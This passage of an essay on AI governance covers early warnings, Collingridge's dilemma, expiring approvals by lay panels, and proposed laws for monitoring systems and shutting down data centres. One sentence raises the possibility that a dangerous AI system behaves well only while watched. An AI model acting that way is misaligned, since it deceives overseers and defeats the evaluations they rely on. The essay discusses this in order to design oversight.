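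This works only if the warnings come first and someone acts on them. A system that could cause a catastrophe might also be able to behave well while people watched it. Scher and colleagues argue that developers need to stop before they have trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones. Controlling use is harder still once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because the company cannot recall the copies.

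Even without copies, a decision becomes harder to reverse over time. Van de Poel takes this problem from David Collingridge, who pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they know more, society has been built around it. If a panel were asked in 2030 to revoke its approval of a system that hospitals and power grids relied on, it would have to consider how many people the withdrawal would kill.

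A company gains by withholding bad news if its permission continues until a panel revokes it. If permission instead expires after a year unless a panel renews it, the company has to come back with evidence. An expiry date would also allow for the fact that panels disperse. Trial volunteers can consent again because they are still in the trial, but a panel's members go home, and a new panel would have to learn the subject from the beginning.

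None of these protections yet gives a lay panel any power over an AI system. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's conditions to AI at work, but it is an ethical analysis, not a trial of the procedure. The Sanders bill would have a federal agency monitor advanced systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. In Britain, more than ten members of parliament have supported an amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency; the campaign group ControlAI advised on it. Both measures would give officials rather than a panel the power to stop a system, and the British order would not stop copies running abroad.
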